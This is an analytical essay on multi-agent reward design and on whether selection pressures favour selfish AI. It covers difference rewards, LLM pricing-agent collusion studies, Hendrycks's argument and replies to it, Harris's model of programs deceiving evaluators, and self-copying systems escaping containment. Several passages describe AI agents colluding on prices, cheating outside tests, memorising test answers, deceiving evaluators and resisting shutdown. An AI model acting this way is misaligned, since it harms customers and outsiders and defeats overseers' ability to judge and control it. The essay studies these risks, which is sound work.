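Here G is the group's total, and G₋ᵢ is the total if agent i had contributed nothing. In the pot game, a contributor's difference reward is always 1 and an idler's is always 0, however many others contribute. G₋ᵢ does not depend on what agent i does, so any action that raises the agent's difference reward raises the group's total by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states that this holds for any reward that subtracts from the group's total something the agent's own move can't affect.

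Team reward, which subtracts nothing, also satisfies this condition, but *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* points out that the reward signal gets worse as the group grows. Subtracting the part of the total that an agent didn't cause removes much of the noise.

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on the bar problem, in which agents choose a night of the week to visit a bar and each night's value depends on how many come. In one version with 168 agents, the best outcome is for six agents to come on each of six nights and the other 132 to come on the seventh. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* compares three rewards over 50 runs. Agents reached the optimum with both team reward and a difference-type reward, but in another version they needed 1,250 weeks with team reward, about five times as long as with the difference-type reward.

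The third reward divided each night's value equally among the agents who came that night. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* notes that these individual rewards add up to the group's total, but the agents did very badly and got worse over time. An agent gains by moving to any night where its share would be larger, even if its arrival reduces the others' rewards by more than it gains. The delivery company's individual scores had the same flaw.

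Calculating a difference reward requires knowing or estimating what would have happened without the agent. The credit can also look odd when agents duplicate or depend on each other's work. If two agents find the same error in a program, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets a difference reward of zero. If a task needs both agents, each gets credit for the whole result. Difference rewards are therefore unsuitable for dividing a payment among the group, though they are still useful for telling an agent whether to change its behaviour.

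### Credit among language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents raise the same problem, because a team may exchange many messages before anyone can check the final answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, argues that the main bottleneck is working out which steps contributed to the reward, and that this gets harder as tasks get longer.

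*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) warns that shared rewards can encourage free-riding, since an agent that adds little still gets credit if its partner succeeds. One solution is to reward each agent for the difference between the team's result and the result without that agent. This method often improved the results of pairs in which one agent thought about a mathematics problem and the other solved it, but the gains varied between models and sets of problems.

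Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace one message instead of removing a whole agent. They go back to the point where an agent sent the message, substitute a different one and let the team continue to the end. Comparing the final rewards shows what the original message added. Because they run the alternative instead of predicting it, the estimate is right on average, with a random error that shrinks as they try more alternatives. In training a team of two, the method beat the strongest baseline. It also used 37% fewer training tokens than another standard method, since only the later messages need to be generated again.

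Both methods are meant to make a team better at a shared task, and the training experiments used two agents. They show that developers can now reward language-model agents for their contributions to a group, but they don't show whether such agents would stay cooperative in a population where some agents are rewarded for other things.

### Evolving a reward for the group

A developer can use a group score to select which motivations agents develop, without working out each agent's contribution. Wang, Hughes and colleagues tried this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), using small neural networks in two five-player grid games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick them too fast destroy the supply.

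Each agent learned from its own reward plus an extra reward from a second, very small network. This reward network took the recent rewards of all five players as input, so it could make an agent value or dislike others' success. The policy networks adapted through training and through copying based on each agent's own return. The reward networks evolved more slowly, under several arrangements.

| Reward network | Who plays together | Result |
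|---|---|---|
| None | Random agents | No reward in Cleanup, early depletion in Harvest |
| None | Similarly cooperative agents | No improvement |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's return | Random agents | No improvement in Cleanup, a moderate one in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's return | Similarly cooperative agents | Very high group return |
| One shared by all five, selected on the group's return | Random agents | About equally high |

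When agents met at random and each had its own reward network, the networks mostly evolved to be selfish. Grouping similar agents together solved this, but the experimenters had to measure how cooperative each agent was. Having agents share a reward network, and selecting that network by the group's return, also solved the problem and didn't require this measurement.

The last arrangement made two closely connected changes, giving agents a shared reward network and scoring them collectively. If all five players have the same reward network, their average individual return is exactly one fifth of the group's return, so ranking networks by either measure gives the same order. As with Muir's families, the result could be described as group selection or as selection among perfect relatives.

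The policy networks were still copied according to individual return, which should favour agents that leave the cleaning to others. Cooperation lasted anyway, presumably because training on the shared reward kept restoring it. This would be an example of premise 5 failing. The evolved networks differed between games. In Cleanup, valuing other players' rewards was enough, but Harvest seemed to need a more complex rule that kept others from taking too much. The networks were small, the games were simple, and the method assumed that every agent could see the others' rewards perfectly.

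### Cooperation against outsiders

If cooperation within a group harms outsiders, selecting on a group score selects for that harm as well.

Replacing individual scores with group scores can make matters worse. Suppose two sellers each choose whether to keep their price high. Keeping it high costs a seller 1 in lost sales, brings the other seller 2 and costs customers 3. If each seller is scored individually, it does better in a single encounter by cutting its price, which is what customers want. If the two sellers are scored as a group, keeping the price high adds 1 to their score, so the behaviour spreads. Only a score that also includes the customers counts the full effect, which is a loss of 2.

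Ranking teams can favour those that harm rival teams, just as ranking agents can favour those that harm rival agents. Muir's families lived in separate cages and could not harm other families, so his experiment doesn't show how groups selected this way treat each other.

Language models can also reach high prices without a group score. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents quickly came to charge more than they would under competition, although nobody told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices, and the agents kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), earlier pricing programs that learned by trial and error could also reach such prices, but they often needed long training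 and competitors could exploit them.

Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested a score that covers both sellers in a market. Two agents running on GPT-5.2 each set the price of one product for 30 periods. They could see each other's prices but not each other's costs or profits, and could not exchange messages. Both had the same additional prompt, initially empty. After they played in four different markets, another language model read the records and rewrote the prompt to raise the sellers' combined profit. It was not allowed to use specific prices or secret signals. Tian repeated this for three rounds and then tried the prompt in four new markets.

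The sellers' total profit did not rise significantly. They already charged more than the competitive price before anyone changed the prompt. After three rounds, each seller's profit was closer to what it would make if a single firm set both prices (p = 0.03), and prices were steadier, including in the new markets. Tian concludes that the agents had learned a more stable form of collusion.

This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The study made several comparisons between rounds, on two measures, so one result at p = 0.03 could be due to chance. The prompts are also mixed evidence. One advised a seller to raise its price when its competitor's price drifted upwards, which would help both keep prices high. But the final prompt mostly recommended charging clearly less than the leading seller, which sounds more like competition.

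The experiment also lacks a version in which each seller has its own prompt, rewritten to raise only that seller's profit. Without it, we can't tell whether the group score steadied the prices or whether any round of rewriting would have done so. Another version could subtract customers' losses from the score. A company that sells one pricing tool to rival shops might well tune it on their combined profits, but the shops would have little reason to pay for a tool that also counted their customers' losses.

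## Does competition between AI systems supply this kind of selection?

In a market, no single person chooses the score and decides what to copy, as somebody did in the training methods, experiments and breeding programmes described so far. Customers keep paying for some AI agents and drop others, firms imitate their rivals' successful products, and developers abandon models that don't sell. If this competition rewards agents that gain at others' expense, selfish behaviour could spread even if every developer scores its own agents carefully.

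### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for natural selection, which Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies to AI.

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions involves genes, and Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Google's Chrome attracted users with features such as tabbed browsing, while Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many websites. Microsoft turned to a new browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design spread because a rival imitated it, even though browsers don't reproduce.

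Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three conditions. Companies, armies and individual users adapt agents to different tasks, which creates variation. New agents resemble old ones because developers modify existing systems or, when training a model from scratch, reuse architectures and data that worked before. Agents also differ in fitness, since more people use the more accurate or efficient ones.

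The first two conditions match premises 1 and 2 of the earlier argument, that agents differ and that copies behave like their originals. The third requires only that some variants spread faster than others, whichever those are. In terms of the Price equation, the conditions make it likely that some trait covaries with fitness. They don't establish whether selfish conduct does or, if so, whether the covariance is positive.

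### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He also claims that it may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition pushes companies and governments to give AI systems more autonomy and to cut back on safety. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

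He uses "selfish" as biologists do, to describe behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would become less common, even though no lion is trying to spread its genes.

The clearest mechanism Hendrycks describes for AI agents involves side constraints, which limit how an agent may pursue its goal. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so he expects it to do better.

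Whether competition favours less constrained agents depends on the penalties for breaking the law. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns 10 and carries a 5% risk of a fine of 100. The expected gain is 10 − 5 = 5, so an agent willing to take it earns more. If the fine is 300, the shortcut loses 5 on average, so an agent that calculates correctly won't take it and will earn as much as a law-abiding one. A larger fine can remove the advantage of weak constraints, but it puts the law-abiding agent ahead only if the other agent misjudges the risk. Customers could also put the law-abiding agent ahead by paying more for one that won't cheat, since an agent that deceives regulators might also deceive its owner.

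Hendrycks lists other traits that could help an AI system spread, including seeming more useful than it is and being hard to switch off. A company will probably keep a system it has built into its daily operations for longer than one it can easily deactivate. This doesn't require the system to want to survive. Companies also keep outdated accounting software because it is built into their operations.

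His historical evidence is that competition has already made AI less transparent. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Systems based on deep learning can do much more, but it is harder to tell how they reach decisions. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that systems spread because they harmed others.

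His definition of selfishness is also broad. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, even without intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, also counts AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. By this standard, the steam drill that competed with John Henry, a folk hero Hendrycks mentions, was selfish too. It is easy to show that competition favours machines that are selfish in this sense, but this doesn't imply that they will deceive people or seek power.

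### Kinship, reciprocity and humans

Cooperation can spread even when agents are scored individually, if help tends to go to other cooperators or is returned. Boudry and Friederich report that Hendrycks thinks neither kinship nor reciprocity is likely to make AI systems altruistic once they surpass humans. Even selfish people need others to achieve their goals, but Hendrycks thinks AIs might eventually not need anyone else.

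The conditions from earlier sections support part of this. Help spreads through kinship only if Hamilton's rule, br > c, holds. An AI system's relatives are its copies and close variants, so r is about zero when it helps humans. Kinship could even make things worse for people if it led copies to cooperate with each other against outsiders.

The incentive for AI systems to reciprocate human help weakens as that help becomes less useful to them. Suppose an AI agent gives up 1 unit of benefit each round to help a person, who returns help worth v units but stops if the agent does. If d is the chance of another round, helping is worthwhile for the agent when d is at least 1/v. That threshold is 0.5 when v = 2 and about 0.91 when v = 1.1. If v is below 1, no chance of another round is high enough.

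However, humans may have something other than work to offer. An agent needs computers and electricity, and the people who control these can cut off an agent that mistreats them. Hendrycks's doubts about reciprocity are therefore convincing only if people lose this control. That loss is part of what his argument is supposed to establish, so the doubts can't independently support the argument.

### Cowen's complaint

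The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80% without giving a model. Cowen said evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models that Hendrycks could have used to support such a conclusion.

Cowen wanted a model to include two things. The first is that people copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least early on, as when users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Few people want ruthless employees, so perhaps few will choose ruthless agents, though he concedes this depends on context.

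The second is that people can use contracts to influence what an AI does, as employers do with workers. In standard economic theory, an agent that doesn't mind risk will do the best possible work if it pays a fixed fee and keeps all the proceeds. An agent that dislikes risk will do somewhat less than the ideal amount. Cowen says that if AIs did no useful work, people might stop investing in them.

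Both suggestions mainly protect the customer. An agent can please its owner by cheating a supplier, and a contract that lets the agent keep all the proceeds gives it more reason to do so. A contract also works only on an agent that wants what it offers. Selection can spread selfish conduct among agents that want nothing, and rewards would change their behaviour only if those rewards affected how agents were trained or copied.

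### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions also cover dog breeding. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders let some dogs reproduce and not others. Yet many breeds became meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Other breeds became vicious because their breeders wanted fighting dogs. All three conditions hold in both cases, so we cannot predict from them which traits will spread.

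Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets the minimal definition, which also covers breeding. He then predicts selfishness from what happens in nature, where selection is blind, meaning that nobody with an outcome in mind chooses which organisms reproduce. In an appendix, he defends ignoring the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits selection favours.

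Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In typical cases, organisms inherit their traits from a few parents and change in small steps. Engineers, however, can redesign an AI system completely or borrow ideas from a rival. Boudry and Friederich argue that such borrowing mixes lines of descent and makes natural selection less effective. But borrowing can also spread selfish conduct. If one firm's agent finds a profitable way to exploit suppliers, other firms can copy the method without copying the agent.

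Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is who controls reproduction. An animal population is domesticated if people decide which animals breed. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI systems were still fully domesticated when they wrote, because humans decided which ones to develop, release and discard.

They point out that domesticated does not mean safe. An army that keeps the weapons that are best at killing has complete control over their reproduction, but the weapons are still dangerous. AI systems can therefore be dangerous without being selfish, because they do what their owners want.

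### Competition in aviation and nuclear power

Hendrycks expects commercial competition to undermine careful breeding. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some risky technologies safer. Airlines, for example, publish their safety records and investigate accidents because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

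Nuclear power is a more relevant comparison than air travel. Passengers who choose a safe airline protect themselves, whereas many victims of a reactor accident would not be the operator's customers. Similarly, a selfish AI agent may harm people who have no say in whether its owner keeps it. Strict regulation helped make nuclear power safer, so the example doesn't show that buyers' choices would have been enough.

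Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate. Engineers understand how a reactor can fail and can write rules for each kind of failure, but a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in many unforeseen ways. Engineers also often can't explain an AI system's behaviour. Boudry and Friederich think neither difficulty makes selection blind. Breeders improved crops and animals for centuries without understanding inheritance, though the results were sometimes bad, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

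### Traits a breeder can't see

The poisonous potatoes show a weakness in the comparison with breeding. Breeders can select only on traits they can observe. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that people act only on visible traits, while nature can act on every internal organ. A developer who wants harmless agents can likewise select only those that appear harmless in tests and in use.

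Boudry and Friederich consider a version of this objection in which an agent works out how humans select AI systems and hides its selfishness. They accept that a selfish agent might do this, but argue that the objection is circular, because an agent that hides selfish aims already has them, and hiding them can't explain where they came from. For natural selection to be responsible, they say, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively.

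The circularity objection applies to selfish objectives but not to selfish conduct. An agent can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere without hiding anything. Suppose a developer copies purchasing agents in proportion to the profit they make for customers. Agents that cheat suppliers by disputing valid invoices are 20% more profitable than honest ones. Before each round of copying, the developer tests all the agents and removes 90% of those that cheat in the tests. At the start, 80% of agents are honest, 19% cheat on all invoices, and 1% cheat only on invoices larger than any in the tests.

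| Rounds of copying | Agents that cheat only on large invoices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 24 | 50% |

The agents that cheat on all invoices almost disappear within three rounds, but the other cheating agents pass every test and gain 20% on honest agents in each round. A chance difference in behaviour is enough to cause this, even if nobody gave the agents a selfish aim or knowledge of the tests. Boudry makes a similar point in *What Does AI Want?* about moths, whose wing markings can deceive predators without the moths knowing it.

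The example depends on the developer never changing the tests. If suppliers complain and the developer adds large invoices to the tests, the same process removes the agents that cheat. Hidden selfish conduct therefore spreads if selection amplifies it faster than developers detect it. Detecting it is easier if the people an agent harms know who is responsible and can reach its developer.

### When AI systems design their successors

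Harris addresses a narrower question than Cowen does, but provides a formal model. The model, introduced earlier, covers AI systems that design their own successors.

1. Each program n proposes a successor m with probability Qₘₙ, which depends only on how program n works.
2. Humans decide how much computing power to give to the program's descendants. This amount is its fitness, fₙ.
3. If yₙ(t) is the amount of program n in generation t, the amount of program m in the next generation is

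yₘ(t + 1) = Σₙ Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ(t)

A program's long-term success depends on its descendants' fitness as well as its own. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The first lineage grows to 3 in one generation and stays there, while the second grows to 2, then 4, then 8. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for the first program and 2 for the second. Selection in this model therefore favours programs that design successful successors.

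Without further assumptions, fitness may not rise. Harris proves that it approaches the highest level any program can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have a fixed minimum chance of producing a faithful copy that only ever makes copies of itself. These copies preserve each improvement. If a program reaches a fitness of 10, its faithful copies multiply tenfold every generation, and lineages that grow more slowly shrink to a negligible share of the population.

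Without the upper limit, a program could always appear that is so much fitter than its predecessors that it swamps all their copies. If many of this program's successors are failures, they will make up a large part of the next generation, and this can happen repeatedly.

### Capability and deception together

Harris then supposes that human evaluators decide how much computing power to allocate, and that a program can raise its fitness both by being capable and by deceiving them. Its total fitness is

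f = f_C + f_D

where f_C comes from capability and f_D from deception. The two traits are inherited independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Under the two conditions above, total fitness approaches its maximum. The sum can reach its maximum only if both parts do, so selection produces programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

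For example, suppose all programs have a capability worth 10, and 1% of them also deceive evaluators, which adds 5. Deceptive programs then get 15 units of computing power for every 10 that honest ones get. If successors resemble their parents, deceptive programs outnumber honest ones after twelve generations. The evaluators control the computers throughout and may sincerely be trying to reward capability.

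This result weakens Cowen's reassurance that people will copy AIs that please them. In Harris's model, selecting programs that please an evaluator produces deception if they can do so without being useful. Hendrycks makes the same point less formally by listing being useful and appearing useful as separate traits that could each help an AI spread.

However, the model assumes that deception doesn't reduce capability. Programs might instead have to divide a fixed amount of effort between the two. If a unit of effort added 1 to fitness when it went into capability and 1.2 when it went into deception, selection would favour programs that only deceive. If deception added only 0.8, selection would favour honest programs.

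The model also leaves out any response by the designers, which Boudry and Friederich consider essential. Harris says that the programs and humans don't adapt to each other's behaviour. The programs don't communicate or compete strategically with each other either. The result therefore shows how selection can favour conduct that harms evaluators, but it can't show whether AI systems would become selfish towards one another.

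### Objective criteria

Harris provisionally concludes that developers could allocate computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving a human evaluator. He acknowledges that they might still exploit the task itself.

Suppose a developer allocates computing power according to how many of 100 automated coding tests a program passes. The first program solves 90% of problems like these, so it passes 90 tests. The second solves only 80% but has also stored the answers to 15 of the tests it would otherwise fail, so it passes 95. The second gets more computing power, although it gives users worse results on new problems. The score is objective and no evaluator was fooled, but it doesn't fully measure what users need.

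An objective score can also measure an agent's own performance fully but leave out its effects on others. In the delivery company described earlier, an exact count of each agent's parcels still favoured agents that blocked the loading bay. The market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated charged agents by an exact count of tokens but nothing for errors, and most answers ended up wrong. A human judge could at least notice such harm, even if the designers of an automatic count had left it out.

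Someone also has to choose the tests. Programs that exploit gaps in the tests keep spreading if the developer never changes them. But if people revise the tests after judging the results, a program can again benefit from making those results look good. Harris's proposal therefore removes one reason for deception to spread, but developers would still need people to look for what the score doesn't measure.

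### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's 2026 PNAS paper, *Evolvable AI*, is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from open competition. Boudry considers this almost the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral systems. PNAS published his reply, *Domesticated, not feral*, on 2 July 2026, according to *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, a post by prior probability.

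Tierra is a simulated ecosystem in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry reports that it has produced parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races. This is good evidence that selfish conduct can evolve when programs control their own copying, but researchers kept these programs confined.

Müller and colleagues argue that some current methods are moving closer to an ecosystem, citing the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own agents' code. Boudry disagrees, because an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its score on two sets of programming tasks that humans chose. The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore still a breeder scenario. Its scoring is automatic, as Harris recommends, but has the same gaps.

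They also disagree about four features of the comparison with domestic animals.

Müller and colleagues say that breeders usually select animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make them harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this is weak evidence about agents that can spend money or run other software.

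Copying is also decentralised. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and many users and competitors influence which versions spread. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who shaped crops and breeds, and argues that their different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. However, people with different tastes may still each judge an agent by what it does for them. The ten shops with delivery vans could have wanted different agents, but each would still have gained from one that blocked the loading bay.

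Selection can continue after a model is released. A company may choose a docile model, but websites may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that evade filters. Boudry accepts this but attributes the harm to the people who choose such versions, so he thinks it is misleading to call the systems selfish. Whatever we call them, versions that benefit their users at other people's expense would still become more common.

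Müller and colleagues also point to deception in existing models. Boudry thinks that language models produce deceptive text mainly because they continue stories as human writers would. He adds that developers retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers a model's fitness. This is true only of deception that developers detect, as the example of the purchasing agents shows.

### If AI systems copy themselves

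Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without supervision, vary, and compete for computing power and money over many generations. Such systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Even then, selection might not stay blind, since an intelligent system could plan its successors. But planning would not make such systems considerate of humans unless they already had a reason to be.

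Removing self-copying programs could be difficult. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose the programs double in number every week, and defenders delete 60% of ordinary copies but only 20% of a rare variant. Each week, the number of ordinary copies is multiplied by 0.8 and the number of variant copies by 1.6. The defenders see the total fall at first, even though the variant they most need to stop is spreading.

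Boudry accepts this argument and thinks some systems will probably escape eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won permanently, and says well-behaved AI systems could help with the defence. The comparison is uncertain because most computer viruses don't evolve, and Boudry and Friederich themselves use them as an example of copying without variation.

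Both sides want to prevent this danger, though they disagree about how close it is. Müller and colleagues' main recommendation is that humans keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to a press release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN. Boudry thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating agents.

### Who controls copying in 2026

In April 2026, Harris wrote that humans still controlled the computing resources that AI systems run on. Later that spring, Boudry wrote that people had controlled the evolution of AI throughout its history. Both were describing who copied AI systems, and neither measured how well this control would hold if a capable agent tried to copy itself.

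Human control over which models are copied can also be split among many users rather than held by one careful breeder. A developer can decide how many copies of a private model to run and when to retire it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't recall them, and each user decides which versions to keep. Open competition among users can then favour selfish conduct towards outsiders, even though a person approves every copy.

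A company could also come to control its agents less directly without any of them escaping. Suppose it gives an agent a budget and lets it start as many copies of itself as it needs. The company still decides how much to spend, but the agent decides what to run. If the company renews budgets according to profit, agents that run more profitable copies will spread, even if those copies profit at other firms' expense. To prevent this, the company would have to check how the copies earned their profit as well as how much they earned.
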